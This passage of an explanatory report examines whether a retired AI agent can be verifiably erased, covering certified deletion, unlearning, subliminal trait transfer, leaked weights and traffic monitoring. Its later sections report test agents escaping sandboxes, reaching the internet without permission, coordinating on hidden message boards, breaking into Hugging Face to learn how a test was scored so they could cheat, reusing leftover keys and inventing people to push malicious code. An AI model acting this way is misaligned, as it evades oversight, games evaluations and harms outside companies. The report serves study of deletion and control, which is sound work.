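The number of qubits has also been an obstacle. Schemes that met the usual security definition without idealised assumptions needed a number of qubits proportional to the security parameter λ for every bit of the message. At 128 qubits per bit, a megabyte of supplier notes would take about a billion qubits. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to nearly one qubit per bit for long messages, or a little over eight million for the same notes. It also achieved about four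 qubits per bit for a second family of schemes, including some for software. An operator could instead put only a short encryption key in quantum form, but the notes would then be ordinary encrypted data, and their secrecy after deletion would depend on the cipher staying unbroken.

A customer may also want to know whether anyone has copied data that it still needs. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) describes a test that lets a client with an ordinary computer check that no hacker has taken a usable copy of its encrypted data from a quantum server. The test leaves the data intact, so the client can repeat it. *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing It* (2026) describes a test of this kind that people other than the one who encrypted the data can run. These tests are the closest cryptography comes to proving that no copy was kept, but they work only for data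 that has been in quantum form since it was uploaded.

### Programs and keys that can be taken back

An agent acts as well as stores information, so it resembles a program more than a message. Programs are harder to protect because the recipient must be able to use them. In *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection*, Aaronson, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain that copy-protection is impossible for any program that someone can learn from its inputs and outputs. An attacker can run the protected program on enough inputs to reconstruct the original, then copy that. For programs that can't be learned this way, they prove that protection is possible in an idealised model, but it can't work for all such programs in the real world.

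In *Software with Certified Deletion*, Bartusek, Goyal and colleagues studied whether a user can run a program for a while and then prove that it is gone. They call the general problem "wide open", but they solved some special cases. In one, called blind delegation, a server runs a hidden program with the owner's help and later proves that it has deleted the program. Earlier schemes were insecure if the server did not follow the protocol. In another, the user can run the program independently, but the result covers only certain programs. It also relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong method of scrambling code that Chung and colleagues say has no standard implementation.

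Leasing a key is easier than leasing a whole program. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (2025) gives the example of a manager who lends a delegate the power to sign documents during a vacation. The delegate receives a quantum key and should no longer be able to sign after returning it or proving its deletion. Kalai, Khurana and Raizes (2026), in *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash*, showed how to return the key using only ordinary communication, for any key-leasing scheme with an efficient quantum check. The owner and the borrower jointly run the check on the key, the owner learns whether it passed, and the protocol discards the key.

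A cryptographic proof that no copy was kept would add little for the invoice agent's payment credential, because the bank can refuse a revoked credential even if copies exist. It would be more useful for a decryption key, because anyone who has the key can decrypt messages without a third party's approval. But revoking the key protects only messages encrypted afterwards, since the agent might already have read the earlier ones.

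### The laboratory demonstration

*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first experimental test of certified deletion. The researchers sent single photons across a laboratory setup at the University of Ottawa and encoded the information in the twist of the light. They tested the original version, which has two possible values per photon, and versions with four and eight.

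| Values per photon | Measured error rate | Highest tolerable error rate | Message bits per message photon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96% | 11.00% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 18.93% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 7.2% | 24.70% | 1.85 |

The errors stayed well below the limits, so the physics works as the theory requires, but only about 1,000 photons a second got through the equipment. With two values per photon, a megabyte of notes would take more than two and a half hours even if every photon carried part of the message.

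The experiment also had no quantum memory, a device that stores quantum states and releases them later, so the recipient had to decide whether to read or delete each photon as it arrived. Hufnagel and colleagues suggest a use that fits this limit, in which a sender keeps transmitting a software licence and the recipient keeps proving that it has deleted the licence until it wants to use it. A storage firm would have to preserve millions of qubits for months, which is much harder.

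Broadbent and Islam call their scheme feasible with existing technology because the honest parties only prepare and measure single qubits, but that claim doesn't cover storing the qubits long-term. Kalai and Raizes expect that a large company might find it worthwhile to buy its own quantum equipment, but that individual users could not afford it. Their scheme doesn't require the customer to buy any, but the server needs a quantum computer.

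### Applying this to an agent

The invoice agent's notes were ordinary, readable data whenever it used them, so putting them in quantum form on the day it was retired would not rule out copies made during the previous year. Whoever ran the model could also read its weights.

Blind delegation might avoid this in principle, because the server never sees the program or its data in readable form. But running a language model this way would require an enormous computation on encrypted data and quantum hardware that can hold the protected states. Learnable programs are also a problem, because someone with long access to an agent can train another model on its answers. The impossibility result doesn't strictly apply here, since the imitation wouldn't be exact. But the imitation could preserve much of what the owner wanted gone, and no certificate for the original would cover it.

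The nightly backup suits this method better, because the storage firm never needs to read it. If quantum storage were available, the manufacturer could upload each backup in this form, keep the decryption key and later ask for a deletion certificate. The certificate would be strong evidence that the firm, and anyone who had broken into its systems, could no longer recover that backup. The certificate would not cover the readable database that the manufacturer backed up, so a supplier who distrusts the manufacturer would still have no proof that its notes are gone.

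## Can a retired agent's influence be removed from trained models?

Deleting the invoice agent's notes and backups does not change a model already trained on the same records. The manufacturer trained an adapter on ten years of its invoices and may also have used the agent's logs to train other models. Whether it can undo this training depends mostly on how the results are stored.

### Separate adapters, merged adapters and successor models

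A common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, LoRA leaves each original matrix *W*₀ unchanged and learns two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *r* is the adapter's rank, which sets how small *B* and *A* are, and α controls the strength of the update. If *W*₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* and *A* together contain 65,536.

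If the provider keeps *B* and *A* in a separate file, deleting every copy of that file removes everything the adapter learned.

An operator can also do the addition once and save only the result, *W*. Suppose one weight was 0.50 and the adapter added 0.03. The merged file contains 0.53, and nothing in it shows which part came from the invoices. Someone who kept the adapter or the original weights can still undo the merge, by subtracting the adapter or restoring the originals. But if the model was trained further after the merge, subtracting the adapter isn't enough, because that training started from the merged weights. The operator would have to return to *W*₀ and repeat the later training.

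A successor model is one that learned from the retired agent's logs or outputs. The manufacturer might, for example, train a new invoice agent on 50,000 payment decisions that the old one made. Deleting the old adapter would not affect the new agent. If the new agent's training is also stored in an adapter, the manufacturer can delete that too, but it would lose the new agent's skills along with the old agent's influence.

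### Exact and certified removal

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been used in training. The surest method, called exact unlearning, is to retrain the model from scratch without that data. This is very expensive for a large model.

Some training systems are designed to make removal easier. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes one called SISA, which divides the training data into separate groups, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers. It also saves each model at several points during training. To remove a record, the operator retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last version saved before that record appeared. This is about 2.5 to 4.6 times faster than retraining everything, but it doesn't work on models trained in the ordinary way.

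Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, aimed for something cheaper that still comes with a guarantee. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the data, *x* the record to remove and *M* the removal procedure. Removal is certified at level ε if, for every set *T* of possible models,

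*e*⁻ᵋ ≤ P(*M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) ∈ *T*) / P(*A*(*D* without *x*) ∈ *T*) ≤ *e*ᵋ

The numerator is the probability that training on everything and then removing *x* produces a model in *T*. The denominator is the probability that training without *x* produces one. With ε = 0 the two are equal, as they are after full retraining. With ε = 0.1 they differ by at most about 10 percent. With ε = 1, examining the model can change someone's odds that *x* was ever in the training data by a factor of at most about 2.7.

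The removal procedure estimates how much a training record shifted the model's weights and moves them back. This leaves a small error that might still reveal the record, so the operator has to add random noise during the original training to hide the error. Errors from successive removals add up, and when they exceed what the noise can hide, the operator must retrain the model.

In one test, a classifier sorted photographs by scene. Removing a record took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining, and the classifier could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Its accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 percent. (These tests used ε = 1 and a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a small probability that the bound fails.)

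The guarantee covers only linear models, whose training has a single best solution. Neural networks don't have this property, so the guarantee doesn't cover the invoice agent's adapter or a language model. It could cover a simple classifier that reads a language model's output, such as one that flags suspicious invoices, if the language model never trained on the company's records.

For language models, developers mostly use approximate methods. Many of these run training in reverse on the data to be forgotten, so that the model becomes less likely to produce it. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that the result depends on the order in which the model learned things. They proved this for a simple linear model. If two copies learn the same two datasets in opposite orders and then undergo the same unlearning, the average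 squared difference between their predictions after *t* steps is eventually at least

*c*(1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where *c* and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data. The copies drift further apart with every step, so at most one of them can match a model retrained without the data.

Yu and colleagues found the same drift in language models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. Forgetting was usually slowest when the model had learned the material last. This is a problem for a company with a merged adapter, because it often trains the model on its own records last. The result is limited to methods that use only the data to be forgotten. Methods that also use the remaining data, or that prepare for removal during training, may do better.

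### Why the weights can't prove it

Suppose the manufacturer says it has retrained a model without one supplier's invoices, and the supplier asks for evidence. Comparing the new weights with those of a properly retrained model would not prove the claim. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different data can lead to the same weights.

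The usual training method works through small batches of examples. It calculates how each example would change the weights and applies the average:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η × (average gradient of the batch)

where *w*ₜ is the weights at step *t*, η sets the size of the step and the gradient is the change that an example calls for. Many batches have the same average. Two examples with gradients of 2 and 4 change a weight exactly as much as two with gradients of 1 and 5. A dishonest company could therefore leave its model alone and rewrite the training log, replacing each batch that contained the supplier's invoices with another that has nearly the same effect. An auditor who repeated the steps in the log would get the recorded weights, within the small error that such checks have to allow.

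Thudi and colleagues call this forging and demonstrated it on standard models and datasets. They conclude that neither a model's final weights nor a full series of its saved versions can prove that a record was left out of training. An auditor can check only that the company ran a particular removal procedure. A model's output can still be strong evidence that it did learn from a record, for example if it recites a confidential invoice word for word.

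Weng and colleagues responded with a way to prove that the procedure ran. Their system combines SISA with a trusted execution environment, and it starts before anyone asks for a deletion:

1. The data's owner uploads the data with a fingerprint of it, and the server trains the model in the protected area.
2. The owner sends a test question. The server returns the answer with a proof that it came from the model trained on that data.
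3. When the owner asks for a deletion, the protected software removes the record from its list of permitted data and retrains every part of the model that the record affected.
4. The owner sends another question, and the server proves that the answer came from the retrained model.

The proof in step 2 prevents the server from later pretending to remove the record from a model that never contained it. The proof in step 4 prevents the server from retraining one model while still answering customers with the old one. Fresh random values attached to the saved versions protect against rollbacks.

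The system doesn't address copies of the data or the model, which Weng and colleagues expressly exclude, citing the cost of storing them. That may be reasonable for a large model but not for an adapter, which can be small enough to email.

### Why a model's answers can't prove it either

Auditors who can't inspect a model's weights usually test its outputs. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no test of this kind can establish that a neural network has lost the information. For any model that passes the test, someone could build a second model that gives the same output for every input but also contains everything the original model knew before the removal, in parts of the network whose connections to the output are set to zero. Both models would get the same score on any test based on outputs.

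The proof doesn't show that ordinary unlearning leaves information behind like this, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, they used 14 methods to make a small image classifier forget the handwritten digit 3. Almost every method reduced the classifier's accuracy on that digit to 0.6 percent or less. Deleting the output that stands for "3" did the same, and that leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

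The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to look for the digit 3 in the network's inner layers. A probe can find traces of the digit even in a network that never saw a 3, because a 3 resembles other digits, so they compared the results with five networks trained without it. None of the approximate methods matched those networks on every probe. Some left more information about the digit than retraining would have, and others left less.

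Another experiment used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a classifier give the wrong answer when an image contains a certain pattern. The researchers planted three kinds, one at a time, then tried to remove each while knowing only a tenth of the images used to plant it. Their edit reduced the backdoor's success rate from between 77 and 100 percent to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent. But one more training step, on a batch that included eight of the backdoor images, brought it back to between 76 and 100 percent. The same step had almost no effect on a network that had never had the backdoor, so the backdoor must still have been present in the edited network.

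Retraining without the known images didn't remove the backdoor at all, because the model still learned it from the other nine tenths. The manufacturer could have a similar problem if it retrained a model without one supplier's invoices but kept payment records that show the same prices.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also built models that allow exact deletion. They fixed part of the network before seeing any data and calculated the rest from sums over the data, so deleting a record mostly means subtracting its contribution from those sums. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining every time, apart from rounding errors. But when the guarantee of exact deletion covered the whole network, the model classified only 49 percent of a standard set of images correctly. Using a network that someone else had already trained raised this to 98 percent, but the guarantee then excluded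 whatever that network had learned.

Even after exact deletion, someone with both the old and the new model could usually tell which records were removed. The researchers tested no language models, so their measurements don't show how much a language model would keep. The argument about outputs, however, doesn't depend on the type of data.

### Does forgotten knowledge return in language models?

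Other researchers have tested language models directly and found that forgotten knowledge often returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that a model can recover forgotten content after training on harmless data that doesn't include it. This shouldn't happen to a model that never had the content. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few related examples fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated examples did not.

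Compression can also undo unlearning. Operators often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and this may round away the small changes that unlearning made. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) tested six methods on an eight-billion-weight Llama model. Every method that relied on reversed training let some knowledge return after compression, although the paper also presents a method that held up. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found a case in which the model's score on the forgotten material stayed at practically zero after both compression and clever prompting, but further training still restored the material.

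*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that removed knowledge can return because most unlearning methods mainly change the strongest patterns in how a model represents information, which are the easiest for later training to restore. Changing weaker patterns made the knowledge harder to recover, so the problem may be partly solvable.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how 12 unlearning methods changed the sensitivity of models' weights to different texts, rather than trying to recover what had been removed. On one model, three methods barely changed the weights' sensitivity to the targeted text. A fourth clearly changed it, but also raised the model's perplexity about 100-fold on related text it was supposed to keep (higher perplexity means worse prediction). Methods that seemed equally good at forgetting could therefore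 have quite different effects on a model.

Most of these studies use public tests about hazardous science or invented people, not company records, so the manufacturer can't use their results to estimate how likely its own invoices are to reappear after removal.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even if the manufacturer removes every sensitive detail from the old agent's logs before training a successor, the problem may remain. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

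Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says the owl.

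In the original experiments with numbers, this happened only if teacher and student started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric explanation. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights. The teacher has moved a small distance ε from them in the direction *d*, where *d* has length 1. If training on the teacher's data moves the student by δ, the squared distance between the two changes by

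‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · *d*)

The product δ · *d* is positive when the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. If the move is also small enough, the whole expression is negative and the student ends up closer to the teacher, whatever the data was about. The same direction would generally have a different meaning in a different base model.

The condition has exceptions. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. A related effect with ordinary text instead of numbers transfers between them more easily, but that text may contain faint clues to the trait.

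The effect also depends strongly on how the student is trained. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights could all change. Feng and colleagues found that the effect also appeared without an adapter when the student had 500,000 lists, contrary to Nief and colleagues' earlier conclusion that it was a by-product of LoRA, a method of training with adapters. Companies often train agents with small adapters, and in these tests students with small adapters needed the least data to pick up a trait.

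Animal preferences are harmless, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred more complex traits between models with the same base.

| Trait | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Predicting the outputs of a random neural network (share of variation explained) | Almost no usable answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |
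| Trying to cheat in a chess game | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |

They also taught a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. The student always fell short of the teacher, and some behaviors transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. The experiments don't show that such transfer is common.

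### Looking for inherited traits

An inherited trait may be hard to notice. Nief and colleagues trained a student model to prefer wolves. It named the wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in 12.9 percent without them, not far above the 8.9 percent of an untrained model.

Checking the training data is also unreliable. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, estimated each example's influence to find and remove the data that carried a trait. In one model, this worked well for a preference for dogs but less well for a preference for elephants. The most effective method they tried usually worked better, but it required several other teacher models with different preferences for comparison.

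Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, tried to identify the topic of a hidden bias from the text that carried it. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the text and 0.46 when they didn't. The manufacturer should therefore examine a successor's training data before deleting the old adapter, and while it still has a record of which model and instructions the old agent used.

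### Does the agent persist in its successor?

Suppose the new invoice agent has inherited the old one's habit of approving freight charges too readily, although none of its training examples mentioned freight. Someone could argue that part of the old agent still exists. The old agent differed from other copies of its base model largely in how it behaved, and some of that behaviour is now in the successor's weights. The argument is stronger when the successor inherits a skill or a hidden rule that it couldn't have learned from the content of its training data. If a successor inherited nearly all of the old agent's behaviour, calling the old agent "gone" would be misleading.

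The other reading is that only the old agent's influence remains. The successor has none of the old agent's credentials or unfinished tasks, and it acts on authority the company gave it separately. The student models in these experiments acquired particular traits, usually in a weaker form, but nothing suggests they acquired the teacher's memory. An agent could also pass the same habit to a hundred successors while it was still running, and it would be odd to call them all the same agent.

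The second reading fits the existing evidence better, because no experiment has come close to transferring a whole agent. But it doesn't make an erasure claim true. If the successor can recite a supplier's confidential prices because it trained on the old agent's logs, those prices are still recoverable, whether or not the old agent survives. An inherited habit without any recoverable records would not contradict a claim that the old agent's stored state is gone, but the company would still need to correct the habit in the new agent.

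## What can be known about copies outside the operator's control?

The manufacturer knows that it trained a successor, but someone else may have a copy of the invoice agent, or of the model it ran on, that the manufacturer has no record of. A copy can get out if the developer publishes the model's weights, if someone steals or leaks the files, or if an agent copies itself.

### Published and leaked weights

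Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, other people had saved the files, and they soon put them back online, which the model's licence allowed.

A leak has much the same result, without the developer's consent. In February 2023, Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, where everyone who downloads a file can also pass it on. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the network had no central server to shut down. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model.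 Mistral had watermarked it. A watermark can help a developer recognise a leaked copy, but it doesn't show how many others exist.

The claim that no copies remain is false for these models, but a stranger who has LLaMA's weights has none of the notes of an agent that a company later built on those weights.

### Can an agent copy itself?

An agent that copied itself would need a model to run on, a computer, and some way to keep both. It could use a model other than its own, since Letta's export format already lets someone restart an agent from its instructions and notes on a model that a provider hosts. An agent could therefore copy itself by taking many gigabytes of weights or just a small file.

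The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simplified settings to test the skills an agent would need to copy itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that two models succeeded in more than 60 percent of the self-replication tests, though AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Stronger models have appeared since. During hacking tests in July 2026, agents reached the internet without permission, took control of another company's servers, stored files in outside accounts and left behind material that later agents used. All of these would help an agent copy itself and stay running, but the tests didn't require agents to copy themselves, so they don't measure how often the whole task would succeed.

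A model can also escape a test environment without taking its weights. The model normally runs on one set of servers, while a separate machine, called a sandbox, carries out its commands. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got out of its sandbox after a researcher told it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*. Anthropic said that the sandbox was separate from the systems that held the model's weights. In such a case, stopping the model on its servers stops the agent, although any ordinary program it started elsewhere may keep running.

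METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident began when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they used a shared service for installing software to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have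 been to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May. An alert on 19 July, 68 days later, led it to stop the tests. One team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a later outage did not know how significant the messages were.

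OpenAI rebuilt the software service on 6 July, which erased the board and its messages, but two days later agents had made another. These agents ran on a model that was trained while agents were using the first board, so it may have learned the habit, and erasing the board would not have removed that from its weights.

METR also describes an agent handing over its work. PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board, met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it several messages containing its findings. The newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. Ending PHASEONE10841's process after the handover would not have ended its project. The newcomer was arguably closer to a copy than to a colleague, since it had the same task and the first agent's findings.

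Leftover files were enough to restore access even after the earlier agents had stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a cache, and used them to create a new administrator credential. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported this. OpenAI notes that these agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running, because they could create another credential whenever they needed one.

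### What OpenAI disclosed about remaining copies

OpenAI's responders disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research model's family had stopped. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The next day, it shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. So a statement on 23 July that the whole family was out of service would have been wrong, even though the company was searching its own systems with outside help.

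The research model still exists. OpenAI moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. New keys protect the stored files from anyone who obtained the old keys, but someone who copied the files earlier and has the old key can still decrypt that copy.

OpenAI does not say whether any weights left its systems. This matters because on 19 July agents had administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI also does not say whether any of these secrets gave access to its stored weights. The agents' recorded reasoning was mostly about passing the test, which gave them no obvious reason to take the weights. This makes it less likely that they did, but does not rule it out.

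### The other test incidents

AISI found its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

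One of the agents had left accounts and files on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) separately says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the leftovers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, but does not mention copies of the models. If AISI used the models through their developers' services, as outside testers usually do, its machines held no weights for an agent to take.

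OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own past tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, according to figures quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In the worst, an agent opened a real company's database containing several hundred rows. Anthropic said the tests ran on infrastructure separate from its internal systems, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. This makes it less likely that an agent could have reached the weights, but it doesn't establish what happened to the other company's data.

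| Incident | Activity | Discovery | Disclosed about what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | First message 12 May; break-in 11–13 July | Security alert, 19 July | Saved versions of the model in restricted storage; nothing on whether weights left |
| AISI | 25–28 July | Alert about outgoing traffic, 28 July | Leftovers on GitHub removed; nothing on copies of models |
| Anthropic | Earliest in April | Review of old runs, after 21 July | Tests ran on separate infrastructure |
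| Irregular, a testing company | OpenAI gives no date | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Problems "no longer active", audit unfinished on 4 August; nothing on copies of models |

### When a search finds nothing

Nobody has reported finding a stray copy of these models, but this is evidence that none exists only if someone searched in a way that would probably have found one. OpenAI's silence about its weights is weak evidence, because outsiders don't know what it checked.

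METR's investigation is more informative because METR estimated what it had missed. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of agents' activity on the main board. OpenAI separately estimated that this board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages that passed through the software service. The board held just over 70,000 messages and files, so roughly 3,700 more could have been elsewhere on the service. PHASEONE10841 needed only a few messages to hand over its notes. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, which the estimate doesn't include.

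The records might be incomplete. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and it thinks large changes to the records are unlikely. It can't rule them out, because agents had gained administrator access the day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigation also stopped at 13 July, six days before the alert. The investigation gives good reason to think that METR didn't miss another project as large as the Hugging Face attack, but METR could easily have missed a single file of notes.

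### Recording everything that leaves

A complete record of network traffic would be better evidence, because it would include any copy that left over the network. Ordinary logs seldom qualify, because they usually list destinations and amounts of data without the contents, and the operator can change them.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a record that the operator could not quietly alter. Like the proposals for wiping the memory of AI hardware, it is meant for checking compliance with international agreements. It would work like this:

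1. A device on every connection between the cluster and the outside world computes a hash of the data passing through.
2. The inspector receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector chooses some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks whether the data fits the work that the operator declared, without showing the data to the inspector.

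An operator could try to hide information in how it sends data, such as the exact timing. The device therefore evens out the timing and replaces some technical fields with random values that both sides help to generate. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can check that only hashes get out. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls.

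The proposal assumes that someone monitors the building for hidden cables or radios that could bypass the device, and that the operator keeps all the hashed data for as long as the inspector may ask for it. The device can't detect a secret hidden within ordinary content, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that to rules about what may be sent. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not tested one.

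Checking a sample of the records works well against large violations, as does sampling the blocks of a device's memory. With 3,200 checks, the inspector has about a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that falsified one record in a thousand. But if the supplier notes left the operator's systems in a single record out of a million, the same number of checks would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. An operator investigating a theft from its own systems could search all the records instead, though it might not recognise an encrypted copy.

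A record also reveals nothing about copies that left before it began or while it was incomplete.

### Why weights are easier to rule out than notes

Traffic records can settle some questions by size alone, even if nobody can read the contents. Let *U* be the amount of outgoing data that the operator can't account for, and *S* the smallest size to which someone could compress a copy. The number of complete copies that left over the network is then at most

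*U* / *S*

Suppose a complete record has 10 gigabytes of unexplained traffic. The sizes below are illustrative, for a model with 70 billion weights.

| Item | Size | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second | Complete copies that would fit in 10 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | None |
| Weights compressed to half a byte each | 35 GB | 5 minutes | None |
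| Adapter | 50 MB | 0.4 seconds | 200 |
| Memory file | 2 MB | 0.02 seconds | 5,000 |

The same traffic record that rules out a copy of the weights is almost useless for ruling out a copy of the notes in the agent's memory file, because the notes might be hidden in traffic that the operator can explain. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token it sends, so a reply of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 megabytes, as much data as the memory file.

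The agents that attacked Hugging Face easily handled files of this size. On 12 July, they encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and put it in a public dataset. They also downloaded a private 731-megabyte file that day. OpenAI's alert came a week later. Both files came from outside OpenAI, so they don't show how much an agent could have sent out of OpenAI unnoticed. But each was far larger than most collections of notes.

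Operators can strengthen the evidence that weights were not copied out by limiting outgoing bandwidth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving groups of chips just enough outside bandwidth to send text, mainly to stop them from training a model together with other groups. The same limit would slow the theft of weights. At 10 megabits per second, 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 31 hours to send, while the memory file would take less than two seconds.

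### Searching for undeclared hardware

If a copy has already left, an investigator could look for the computers running it. Research on international AI agreements treats this as a separate problem from checking known data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six independent kinds of evidence that countries could combine. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower reports, interviews with staff and information from intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider the technical methods promising but say that many don't exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

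Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. The chip supply is easier to monitor because few companies make the chips, whereas a group of small sites can work together as one large data centre. Inspectors could start now by counting chips and installing cameras. Future chips might also allow their location to be checked by measuring how quickly they exchange messages with known servers, though someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the result.

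These methods suit large projects. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for months, and Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount. A stolen model with 70 billion weights could run on a single server with a few chips. Someone who had only the invoice agent's instructions and notes would need no AI chips of their own, because they could keep the file on a USB stick and later rent a model to run it. If a former administrator took such a file, a colleague who knew about it would be much more likely to reveal it than a count of chips would.

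## What do today's retirement certificates and deletion orders attest?

A company that retires an ordinary agent seldom has a complete traffic record or a cryptographic proof. It may have an official checklist to follow, and in rare cases a regulator orders it to destroy a model and swear that it has done so. Most of these documents address the erasure claim, and nearly all rely on the word of whoever did the deleting.

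### Official guidance for retiring an agent

The Australian Government has written decommissioning rules specifically for agents in an addendum to its technical standard for AI. Government agencies already had to "securely decommission or repurpose all computing resources" that an AI system used. For each agent, they must also shut down its processes, decommission "any agent-specific data or memory", and ensure that they have removed or repurposed the tools, logs and resources unique to it.

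These rules cover much of what an agent consists of, including its memory. But they don't name anyone to check the work or describe what evidence an agency should keep. They also don't cover tasks the agent has already passed to other organisations, or its notes in a store shared by several agents. An agency could meet the criterion for its own systems while a contractor's sub-agent kept working.

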